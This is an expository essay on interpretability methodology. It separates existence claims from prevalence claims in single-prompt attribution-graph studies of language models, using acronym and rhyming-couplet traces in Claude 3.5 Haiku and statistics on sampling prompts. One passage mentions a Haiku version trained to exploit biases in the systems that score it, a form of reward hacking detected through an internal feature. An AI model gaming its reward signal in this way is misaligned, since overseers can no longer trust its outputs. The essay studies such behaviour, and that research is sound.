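# Existence claims and prevalence claims in single-prompt interpretability case studies

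## How a single-prompt case study is made, and the two kinds of claim it invites

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network computes internally, in terms a person can follow. Much of their evidence about large language models comes from case studies of single prompts. They give a model one piece of text, trace how it produces the next word, and then alter the steps they think they have found to see whether the output changes. An influential collection of such studies appeared on 27 March 2025, when the AI company Anthropic published two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

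A trace of this kind can show that a mechanism exists in a model, but one trace cannot show how often the model uses it. This is mostly because of how researchers make the trace.

### Tokens, layers and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Generating a poem takes one run per token.

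As the model runs, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream, and each layer in turn adds to these lists. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a set of weights called the attention pattern determines how much each position draws on each earlier one. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately, using simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into scores for the candidate next tokens.

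Most of a model's neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features instead of inspecting single neurons. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that tends to be active for one recognisable concept. To label a feature, a person reads the passages on which it is most active. Ameisen and colleagues called one feature in the 18-layer test model they used "digital" because it responds to "digital" and "digitize" but not to other words. They called another "say dag" because it is active just before the letters "dag".

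These labels are human judgements, and some are wrong. Arithmetic is the easiest place to check them, because researchers can test a feature on every two-digit sum. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found many mistakes in labels they had based only on text examples. In one case, they had labelled a feature as covering any sum that ends in 5, when it covered only a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

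### The replacement model

Features have to come from somewhere, and in the March 2025 work they came from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). This is a trained substitute for a model's MLP layers that expresses their work through sparsely active features. A feature at a given layer takes its input from the residual stream at that layer and contributes to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. In symbols, for layer $\ell$:

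$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ is the activity of the features, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the CLT's estimate of the real MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, which keeps most features off most of the time. Training minimizes the squared difference between the estimate and the real output, plus a penalty for having many active features.

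The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Replacing a model's MLPs with a CLT produces a replacement model, the more interpretable copy on which researchers do the tracing. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had limited the set to prompts the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude uninteresting ones. That fit is too loose to explain the original model, so the researchers tighten the fit separately for each prompt.

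### Drawing the graph

Ameisen and colleagues, for example, introduce the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The organisation is invented, and the 18-layer model completes its acronym with "DAG" at a probability of about 99%.

The researchers first run the original model on the prompt and record what happens inside it. They then build a local replacement model, which uses the CLT in place of the MLPs. Its attention patterns are fixed to those from the recorded run, as are the scaling factors that the original model uses to keep its numbers in range. Finally, at every position and layer, the researchers add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's estimate. Because the error terms correct whatever the CLT got wrong, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this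 match does not guarantee a shared mechanism.

From this copy they compute an attribution graph: a diagram, made for one prompt, of which features influenced which others and the output. *Circuit Tracing* lists four kinds of node, namely the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

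which is the activity of the source multiplied by the weight of all the direct paths between the two. With attention and scaling frozen, these influences simply add up, so the edges entering a feature sum to its total input. In the acronym graph, the strongest input to one "say DA" feature comes from a "digital" feature (0.098) and the next from an "analytics" feature (0.083). The third strongest (0.071) comes from an error node. Nobody can interpret an error node or trace it further back.

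Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning step keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, and at the default setting it removes about nine nodes in ten at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained. For another acronym prompt, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. (Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens, as against error nodes.)

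What remains is still too much to read, so a person groups the features by hand. In the acronym prompt, three separate features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers merge the three into one "supernode". They tried automatic clustering but found no version that covered the groupings they needed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes the manual step as "labor-intensive, subjective", and making sense of one graph can take a researcher over an hour. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) later proposed a clustering technique that reduces this labour, but *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relied on human experts to derive the final circuit, meaning the set of connected features said to carry out the task.

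The finished diagram for the acronym has three main paths. "Digital" leads to "say D", "Analytics" to "say A" and "Group" to "say G", and these combine into "say DAG". The word "National" barely appears in the diagram. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts by shaping the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

### Testing it in the original model

The graph describes the copy, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by suppressing, adding or swapping features in the original and checking whether its output changes as predicted. For the acronym, they set every feature in a supernode to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing "Digital" weakened "say D". Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA" group, as expected from the graph.

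The intervention experiment is the strongest part of a case study because it gives a causal result in the real model. The result is coarser than it looks, since researchers usually perturb whole groups of features, hold the attention patterns fixed, and report the range of layers where the effect is greatest. Some agreement is also automatic, because the procedure blocks indirect effects at layers before the end of the intervention. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and rely mostly on changes in the model's output. They also fixed their labels and groupings before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

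Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more broadly. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the upstream feature. Predictions were reasonably accurate a few layers downstream but much worse further on.

Other groups can now repeat this procedure. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for drawing attribution graphs on open-weight models, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a set of replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of the Anthropic case studies using a model's own neurons instead of a CLT and obtained analogous results, which bears on the worry that the mechanisms are artifacts of the CLT.

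### Why the graph belongs to its prompt

The error terms are differences measured on one prompt, and the attention patterns are recorded from that same prompt, so changing even one word means building a new local replacement model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) says that the patched copy behaves identically to the original, "but only on the given input". Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which fits a curve closely around one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

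The features themselves may not carry over to other prompts either. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. Haiku had many narrower features for what a person would call one concept, "say during", and each was active on only some of the prompts. Counting how often one feature recurs will therefore tend to undercount the mechanism it belongs to.

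In principle, one could avoid depending on a prompt by directly reading the CLT's fixed weights between features. In practice, most of these weights are hard to interpret, partly because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them. The approach worked well for addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could restrict the analysis to features active on at least one of 10,000 sums, but few tasks have inputs that are so easy to list.

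Newer tools fill some of the gaps inside a graph, though each graph still describes only one prompt. A follow-up post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds an explanation of why the model attends where it does, which the original graphs left out. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, now offers graphs with interpretable attention nodes, built by the OpenMOSS group.

The gaps have not closed. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) reports an average completeness of 0.902 for its best CLT on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base. The CLT's average replacement score, a stricter measure that counts only influence traceable all the way back to the prompt's tokens, was 0.617. Both averages cover 100 prompts, which the paper calls a substantial evaluation given the computation required, and exclude prompts whose next token is trivial to predict.

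### Existence claims and prevalence claims

An existence claim is a claim that a model uses a given mechanism in at least one case. A prevalence claim is a claim about how often a model uses a mechanism across a stated set of prompts, called the prompt population, such as all rhyming couplets or all two-step factual questions.

If a plumber opens a wall in one house on an old street and finds a lead pipe, then there is lead piping on the street, whatever pipes the other houses have. To find out whether most houses on the street have lead piping, someone has to decide which houses count, open a fair number of walls without knowing what is behind them, and allow for the lead pipes a plumber would miss. If the plumber chose the first house because its tap water had tested badly, that house is a poor guide to its neighbours.

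On one prompt, the 18-layer model assembled the acronym "DAG" from separate features for each letter, and the interventions support that existence claim. "The model assembles acronyms letter by letter" is a prevalence claim that doesn't specify which acronyms it covers. One graph for an invented organisation can't show whether the claim holds for NATO, which the model may simply recall because it appeared many times in training, or for names whose acronyms skip the small words. The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse in English because a sentence such as "the model plans its rhymes" can describe a single observed case or a general pattern.

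### What the March 2025 paper claims for itself

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues make the narrower claim near the start, writing that their examples "serve as existence proofs". They suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond those examples, but add that "we cannot guarantee it". They are blunter in the limitations section: "Our results are only claims about specific examples." For example, they think planning in poems is probably widespread, but they expressly decline to claim that it is.

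The same section also limits the existence claims. The authors expect that even their chosen examples involve other mechanisms they do not see, and almost every prompt they investigated showed several pathways working in parallel. A successful case study therefore supports the claim that a mechanism contributed to the answer, but explaining how the model got the answer would also require accounting for the rest of the computation.

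The authors report that their method gives "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and say that the figure is hard to quantify precisely. It measures how often the method succeeds, not how often Haiku uses the published mechanisms, and a failed trace is no evidence that a mechanism was absent. The denominator is also loosely defined, since it consists of whatever prompts the team happened to try.

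The failures also follow a pattern. The method does worse on prompts that are longer than about a hundred tokens, require long chains of internal reasoning, contain obscure names, or have answers that do not depend on any single token. In the graph for an obfuscated request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly answered "B". The graph traced that answer to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)" but did not show how the model had picked out 1945, because that step happened through attention.

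The published cases are the ones the authors found interesting among what was left. Choosing which examples to study or publish after seeing which ones gave a clear result is selection, and Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". Their follow-up validation experiments guard against a false explanation of a chosen prompt, but they cannot make the chosen prompts typical.

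The wording is not always so careful. The paper's introduction also states that Haiku "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps", which is a claim about frequency that a few worked examples cannot support. In at least one place, though, the authors did measure a rate. They studied a version of Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the systems that score its answers, and found a feature representing those biases. The feature was active on all 100 short prompts laid out as a conversation with an assistant, and on one of the same 100 without that layout. This is a sound prevalence claim because it has a stated population and a denominator. Checking whether one feature is active on a prompt takes a single run of the model and no reading of graphs, while measuring a rate for a whole circuit would need a trace or an intervention on every prompt in the sample.

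## What one example can and cannot establish

A researcher who has traced how one model wrote "DAG" could draw at least seven conclusions. The narrowest is about the copy of the model used for the tracing, and the broadest is about language models in general. Each broader conclusion needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it.

| Claim | In the acronym example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
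| The replacement model did this on this prompt | In the copy, "say D", "say A" and "say G" combined into "say DAG" | The attribution graph, including its error nodes |
| The original model did this on this prompt | The same happened in the 18-layer model | Interventions that change the original's output as predicted |
| The model can do this | It would do the same for a similar name | A few close variants of the prompt |
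| The model does this across a template | It does so for any invented name in the same sentence | Traces or interventions on names drawn at random |
| The model does this across a task | It does so whenever it writes an acronym | A random sample from a stated population of acronym prompts |
| The model does this in general | It builds answers from parts instead of recalling them | Samples from many different tasks |
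| Other models do this too | So do other companies' models | The same measurements in a range of models |

To test whether a graph of the replacement model also describes the original model, researchers have to intervene on the original. Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons why the results may not match the graph. Mechanisms missing from the graph may swamp an effect that it predicts, or a path of several steps in the replacement model may not exist in the original, a failure they call "mechanistic unfaithfulness".

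One example shows that a model can do something only in the sense that it did it once. People who say "the model can do this" usually also mean that it would do it again on a similar prompt. Running the same prompt again can't show that, because a model with fixed weights computes essentially the same probabilities from the same text every time. The researcher has to change the prompt, for example by making the group "Regional" instead of "National". Swapping features between prompts also helps. If the researcher replaces the features for one word with those for another and the output changes to match, the later steps evidently work for both words. But the researcher put those features there, so the swap doesn't show how often the model activates them unaided.

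Any claim about a template or something broader needs a defined population of prompts. A template defines one easily, but all its prompts share the same grammar and punctuation, so even a rate of 95% across the template would not establish how the model produces "NATO". For a whole task, researchers have to decide which items to include and how much weight to give each. Counting every acronym once gives most of the weight to obscure organisations, while weighting acronyms by how often people write them favours famous ones, which a model is more likely to have memorised. The same model could therefore assemble most acronyms under the first weighting and recall most of them under the second.

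The psychologist Tal Yarkoni opens *The generalizability crisis*, a critique of his own field, with a joke about the same range of claims. Three travellers see a black sheep from a train in Scotland. The astronomer concludes that Scottish sheep are black, the physicist that some are, and the mathematician only that there is one sheep, black on at least one side. Yarkoni calls the astronomer's habit "fast" generalisation, which assumes a finding holds everywhere until someone shows otherwise. "Slow" generalisation confines a finding to situations very like the original until further studies widen it. In one of his examples, an experiment found that reading words about cleanliness changed how people rated moral dilemmas. The fast conclusion is that cleanliness makes moral judgements less severe, while the slow one applies only to students from one university, the 40 words and the six dilemmas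 used.

*"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, a blog post replying to Yarkoni, objects that even the slow approach can be too generous, because the relationship may not hold even in the situation where researchers observed it. Single-prompt studies face the same risk at the top of the table, since a graph may be inaccurate even for the prompt it was built from.

### "Never", "always" and "usually"

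One sound trace is enough to refute the claim that a model never uses a mechanism. The neuropsychologists Caramazza and Coltheart give the example of snowflakes in *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on*. A theory of how snow forms predicts that a crystal can have 3, 6 or 12 sides but never 4, 5 or 8. One crystal with five sides would refute the theory, however rare such crystals were. How much we learn from such a refutation depends on whether the claim was plausible beforehand.

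Refuting "always" with a trace requires a prompt on which the mechanism is absent, and absence is hard to show because a graph can miss a mechanism that is present. Finding a different mechanism doesn't rule out the first, since several often run in parallel. An intervention that has no effect doesn't rule it out either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, notes that switching off a component can leave a model's behaviour unchanged because redundant pathways compensate.

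Claiming that a model usually uses a mechanism is different from claiming that it can, and one example provides little evidence of how often it does. We would expect to eventually find an acronym assembled from its letters whether the model assembles every acronym this way or only one in a thousand.

### What a random draw would add

Suppose a researcher draws prompts at random from a stated population and can tell without error whether the model used the mechanism on each. The Clopper–Pearson interval is the standard cautious way to estimate a range for the true rate from the resulting count. At the 95% level, it excludes any rate that would give less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, or less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as low.

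If all $n$ draws show the mechanism, the upper end is 100% and the lower end $p_L$ solves

$$p_L^{\,n} = 0.025, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_L = 0.025^{1/n}.$$

One success in one draw gives an interval from 2.5% to 100%. This counts against the mechanism being a one-in-a-thousand oddity, but it is compatible with almost any rate a reader might care about. Four successes in four draws give an interval from 40% to 100%. With no failures, it takes six draws to put the whole interval above one half, which supports "usually" in its weakest sense, and 36 draws to support "at least nine times in ten".

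If none of $n$ draws shows the mechanism, the usual upper bound is the rate at which a blank result would have had a 5% chance:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_U \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred prompts without a single case thus put the rate below about 3%. (This bound is one-sided. The two-sided interval reaches about $3.7/n$.)

Real methods can miss a mechanism that is present. A method's detection rate is the percentage of such cases that it catches. If that rate is 25% and the method finds the mechanism in none of 100 prompts, the result puts the rate of detected cases below 3%, but the rate of actual cases only below about 12%. Nobody has published a detection rate for the mechanisms in the Haiku study. The study's reported success rate of about a quarter measures something else, but it gives little reason to assume a detection rate near 100%. Because its method can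 miss mechanisms, the study says that a clean result could count for little in a safety audit.

All these figures apply only if the prompts are drawn at random. If a researcher picks four prompts because they look likely to work and all four do, the formula still yields 40%, but that number no longer applies to the population.

### What selection does to the evidence

Suppose a model uses some mechanism on 2% of prompts, and a team traces 100 prompts. The probability that the mechanism turns up at least once is

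$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

If the model uses the mechanism on half of all prompts, the probability of finding an example is almost 1. So a reader who learns only that the team found one still can barely tell which of the two rates is right. The finding favours "half" over "2%" by odds of 1 to 0.87, or about 1.15 to 1. If the team had drawn one prompt at random, traced only that one, and found the mechanism there, the odds would have been 0.5 to 0.02, or 25 to 1. The published trace could be identical in both cases, so a reader needs to know how the team chose it.

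Researchers who look for anything interesting, rather than for one particular mechanism, are even more likely to find rare mechanisms. If a model had fifty mechanisms, each used on 2% of prompts, a team tracing 100 prompts would expect to find about 43 of them. The team could fill a very long paper with striking examples even though none of the mechanisms is common.

Imperfect detection also biases the sample toward mechanisms that are easy to detect. With a detection rate of one in four, the 2% mechanism has a 39% chance of being found in 100 prompts, while one used on 8% of prompts has the same 87% chance as before. A rare mechanism that is easy to detect can therefore be as likely to be published as one that is four times as common but hard to detect.

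A log of the attempts would solve much of this problem. If the team reported that it had traced 100 randomly drawn prompts and found the mechanism on two, the 95% confidence interval for the mechanism's prevalence would run from about 0.2% to 7%. Readers could not estimate prevalence from those two examples if the other 98 results were left out.

### Why study single examples anyway

Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries people make with it. They describe interpretability as a field "still in search of the right abstractions", in which description has to come before measurement. Training may give a model mechanisms that nobody anticipated. Once someone has a hypothesis, simpler tools can often test it, such as a linear probe, a basic classifier that detects a concept in the model's internal activity. Lindsey and colleagues expect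 that coming up with the hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, and increasingly so as models improve. Each wrong guess also means another round of probing. They report that with a good graph, a trained person can pick out the key mechanisms in under ten minutes.

It is hard to say whether researchers would have guessed the Haiku mechanisms without the graphs. The authors think not, but they call this answer subjective, since they didn't register their guesses in advance or run a blinded comparison. Even if they are right, the microscope argument justifies studying single prompts and publishing the findings, but not claiming how often a mechanism occurs. Robert Hooke saw cells in a slice of cork in the 1660s, but biologists didn't conclude that plants and animals in general are made of cells until the 1830s, after examining many more slices.

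In *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), the psychologist Douglas Mook gave a broader defence against the common complaint that laboratory findings lack external validity, meaning that they may not hold outside the laboratory. He argued that many experiments were never meant to produce findings that do. An experiment may instead test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, or show "what can occur, even if it rarely does". He added that an artificial setting can sometimes strengthen a conclusion.

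The acronym prompt, with its invented organisation, illustrates that last point. A random sample of real organisations would be more representative but worse evidence that the model can build an acronym, because recall could explain many of the answers. However, anyone who uses Mook's defence and relies on "even if it rarely does" gives up the claim to know how often it does.

Neuropsychology offers a bolder argument, because it draws general conclusions from single cases. Researchers in this field study people with brain damage to learn how the undamaged mind works. Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, made the case for doing so one patient at a time. As Caramazza and Coltheart later summarised the reasoning, suppose that a mental ability depends on $n$ components joined by $m$ pathways, and that damage can strike each of them independently.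 There are then $2^{m+n}$ possible patterns of damage. Ten components and ten pathways give more than a million. Two patients will almost never match, so a group average would blend different disorders. (The independence is an idealisation. Strokes follow the blood vessels, so some patterns recur.)

Research on Broca's aphasia shows that individual cases can refute a general explanation. People with this disorder have trouble with grammar, and early researchers blamed damage to a single system for both understanding and constructing sentences. Then researchers found some patients who had lost only the ability to understand sentences and others who had lost only the ability to construct them. One reliable case of each kind was enough to rule out the single-system explanation, without a survey of aphasic patients.

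Medina and Fischer-Baum (2017), in *Single-case cognitive neuropsychology in the age of big data*, add that a larger sample doesn't fix a badly defined question. They doubt that 500 brain-imaging studies of "language" would teach much more than 25, because language is not one process. A prevalence rate for "reasoning prompts" would have the same problem. An average can also hide an effect's prevalence. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* points out that a significant difference between group means doesn't show how many subjects had the effect. Suppose that suppressing a feature lowers the probability of the right answer by an average of ten percentage points across 1,000 prompts. The feature might matter a little on every prompt, or it might be essential on 100 and irrelevant on the other 900.

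### Whether prompts are like patients

Generalizing from one patient to everyone requires an extra premise, which Caramazza and Coltheart call the universality assumption, that healthy people do not differ in kind in the mental architecture they use for a given task. Two patients may now have very different systems, but under this assumption they had the same one before their injuries, and that is the system the researcher wants to understand. Caramazza and Coltheart hold that neither cognitive neuropsychology nor cognitive psychology can do without the assumption.

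Critics think the universality assumption, that what holds in one case holds in general, fails too often. *Botallo's error, or the quandaries of the universality assumption* (Bartolomeo, Seidel Malkinson and de Vito, 2017) gives the example of Leonardo Botallo, an Italian surgeon who announced in 1564 that he had discovered a channel in the heart. He had found it in a calf and described it as also present, though smaller, in humans. The channel was a fetal structure that normally closes, but it had persisted in the few hearts he examined, so he mistook it for part of normal adult anatomy. His evidence supported an existence claim, but he published a prevalence claim, which was false.

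Minds also vary. Most people asked to mark the middle of a line err slightly to the left. Bartolomeo and colleagues describe a study that linked the size of this error to the size of a nerve tract in the right half of the brain. Three participants erred to the right, and in them the corresponding tract was larger on the left. A researcher who tested only one of those three would have got the normal pattern backwards. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* criticises the same step in neuropsychology, where researchers find a split between two abilities in one patient and then presume that it reveals everyone's mental architecture.

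Neuropsychologists have to assume that the people they study share an architecture. That assumption looks much safer for prompts given to one language model, because every prompt runs through the same weights. Botallo's problem of generalising from one heart to others returns only when someone generalises to other models.

But a shared architecture doesn't show how often a mechanism is used, in patients or in language models. Many psychologists believe that a skilled reader has two ways of reading a word aloud, recognising it whole and sounding out its letters. Patients who have lost one and kept the other are good evidence that both exist, but not evidence of how many words on this page a healthy reader sounds out. Likewise, a language model's weights fix which mechanisms are available, but which ones it uses depends on the prompt. Caramazza's argument therefore supports existence claims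 about language models well, perhaps better than it ever did for people, but it doesn't support prevalence claims.

There is also direct evidence that a connection's effect can vary between inputs even when the model's weights are fixed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated the exact effect of each connection between components of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on individual inputs. Even among inputs for the same simple task, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. This is a large variation in strength, but it is not by itself a difference in kind, which is all the universality assumption rules out. For example, a connection whose effect averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 may still push in the same direction on nearly every prompt.

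The comparison with patients also breaks down because a single-patient study tests its one subject on many words, pictures or sentences. According to Medina and Fischer-Baum, researchers often need months or years of experiments, many of them designed for that one patient, to attribute a deficit to a particular function. A single-prompt study has one subject and one item, so its nearest counterpart in neuropsychology would be a study of a patient who answered one question.

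### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have argued about samples of test items for half a century. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticized experiments that tested people on a limited set of words and drew conclusions about the whole language. The usual statistical tests allowed for the chance that other people would have responded differently, but not for the chance that other words would have produced different results.

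The same reasoning applies to prompts. Let $y_{ij}$ be the $j$-th measurement of some effect on prompt $i$, such as how far the model's answer shifts when a researcher suppresses a group of features:

$$y_{ij} = \beta + u_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $\beta$ is the average effect in the prompt population, $u_i$ is how far prompt $i$ departs from that average, and $e_{ij}$ is measurement noise. With $k$ measurements on each of $n$ randomly drawn prompts, the variance of the overall mean is

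$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nk}$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of $u_i$ and $e_{ij}$. More measurements per prompt shrink only the second term. In a language model that term is close to zero already, because the same intervention on the same prompt gives nearly the same result each time. A single-prompt study therefore measures $\beta + u_1$ with great precision and has no means of separating the two. It can't estimate $\sigma_u^2$ at all, since one prompt shows no spread. Ten interventions on one prompt test the explanation of that prompt ten times over, which is worth doing, but the sample of prompts is still one.

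Yarkoni shows how misleading the resulting precision can be. He simulated 20 experiments on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of words that spell out other colours. Each experiment had 20 new participants, with 200 trials each. When his analysis ignored the differences between people, the 95% interval from any one experiment missed most of the other experiments' estimates. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with linguistic materials. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only among people, or only among items, could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which is at least half the time for a test with an intended rate of 5%. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, credit Clark's critique with a profound effect on how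 researchers had analysed such data over the previous two decades.

Clark and Mook disagree less than they seem to. In Yarkoni's terms, a factor is fixed if changing it would change the question, and random if it could vary between studies without changing the question. If the claim is that the model assembled "DAG" from its letters, the prompt is fixed and Clark would have no objection. Concluding from the same data that the model assembles acronyms in general would commit the fallacy Clark described, because the prompt is then at best one random draw.

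### Stating the scope and ruling out flukes

Because the problem lies in the wording, one remedy is to set rules for it. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, proposed that every empirical paper in psychology name the populations of people, situations and stimuli to which its findings should apply, and justify the choice. They argued that without such a statement, readers assume the findings generalise as broadly as possible.

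For the acronym study, such a statement might say that the authors expect the same mechanism for invented three-letter names in similar sentences, because nothing in the graph depended on these particular words. It might add that they have no evidence about well-known acronyms or names containing "of" and "the". The limitations section of the Haiku paper confines the results to specific examples, but it mostly doesn't state the population in which the authors expect each mechanism to recur. If it did, other researchers could sample that population.

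Scope statements don't help if the mechanism was never there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the thousands of comparisons involved found brain activity that tracked the emotions in the pictures. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights. When the untrained network was given 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe could still tell positive from negative ones with some success.

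Its main recommendation is to run the same analysis on something known to lack the mechanism and see whether the real result stands out. With $B$ control runs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so as few as 20 runs can give a p-value below 0.05. For the acronym prompt, a researcher might suppress 20 randomly chosen groups of active features, each as large as the "Digital" group, and check whether any of them disrupts the answer as much. If none did, that would strengthen the existence claim but not the prevalence claim.

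For circuits meant to describe a whole task, Méloux and colleagues recommend a check that bears on generality. The researcher resamples the set of prompts at least 100 times, finds the circuit again each time, and reports the average overlap between the resulting circuits. The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable, and their own circuits averaged 0.56. Researchers who study one prompt can't run this check because they have no set of prompts to resample.

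*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them. That exemption covers an attribution graph on its own, which Lindsey and colleagues also treat as a hypothesis. It is harder to extend to what they call an existence proof, because that is a finding about the original model and can be a false positive.

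## A rhyming couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, Haiku wrote the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers wanted to know at what point the model came up with the word "rabbit".

A model that writes one token at a time could improvise a rhyme, writing most of the line without regard to it and choosing the last word only on reaching it. It could also plan, choosing an ending before the line begins and writing towards it. The finished line doesn't show which happened. Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, completes the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no evidence that it had planned that ending.

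Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that Haiku improvises, and report that they did not think of planning features until they saw them. They are therefore less likely to have interpreted the graph to fit a theory they already held, but this doesn't show how often Haiku plans.

### Features on the newline

The researchers built the graph by working back from the word "rabbit". An important group of features was active on the newline token between the two lines, before Haiku had written any of the second. Features on "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for rhymes with "it" and similar sounds. These activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn promoted "say 'rabbit'" features just before the end of the second line. If Haiku had improvised, the important features should have been near the end of the second line, some for the rhyme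 and some for the meaning, and "rabbit" would have satisfied both.

The graph alone is weak evidence of a plan. The "rabbit" feature seems to be the ordinary feature for that word, and a line about a carrot might activate it whether or not the model needed a rhyme. The tracing method can also get the steps wrong. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy model with a known internal structure, in which a cross-layer transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. The case for planning therefore depends on the experiments in which the researchers changed the newline features in Haiku itself.

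### Changing the ending

Lindsey and colleagues made each change under two conditions. In the first, Haiku had already written "His hunger was like a starving" and generated only the ending. In the second, it wrote the whole line from scratch 500 times. They usually suppressed a group of features by setting it to minus ten times its normal activity. The table gives the most common endings they report.

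| Change at the newline | Ending when the line is almost written | Last word when Haiku writes the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, several others at 1% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
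| Suppress "rhymes with it" | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Suppress "rhymes with it" and inject "rhymes with ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

When the line was almost written, suppressing "rabbit" made the model end it with "habit" 95% of the time, which rhymes but makes little sense after "starving". Suppressing the rhyme features instead led to endings such as "jaguar" and "cobra", which made sense but didn't rhyme.

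The researchers also suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and boosted the "green" feature at different tokens, one at a time. The probability of "green" as the last word rose only when they did this at the newline. Varying the position also served as a control, because if the "green" feature simply made Haiku more likely to say "green" next, injecting it just before the last word should have worked at least as well.

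The results in the right-hand column are more varied than the rabbit example suggests. Haiku ends the line with "rabbit" when it always picks the most likely token, but when it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, only 22% of lines end that way. Another 34% end in "it", as in "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it". Suppressing the features for both planned words barely changed the share of "it" endings, so most of those lines evidently didn't depend on these features. They did depend on the rhyme features, because "it" was no longer among the most common endings once the researchers suppressed those.

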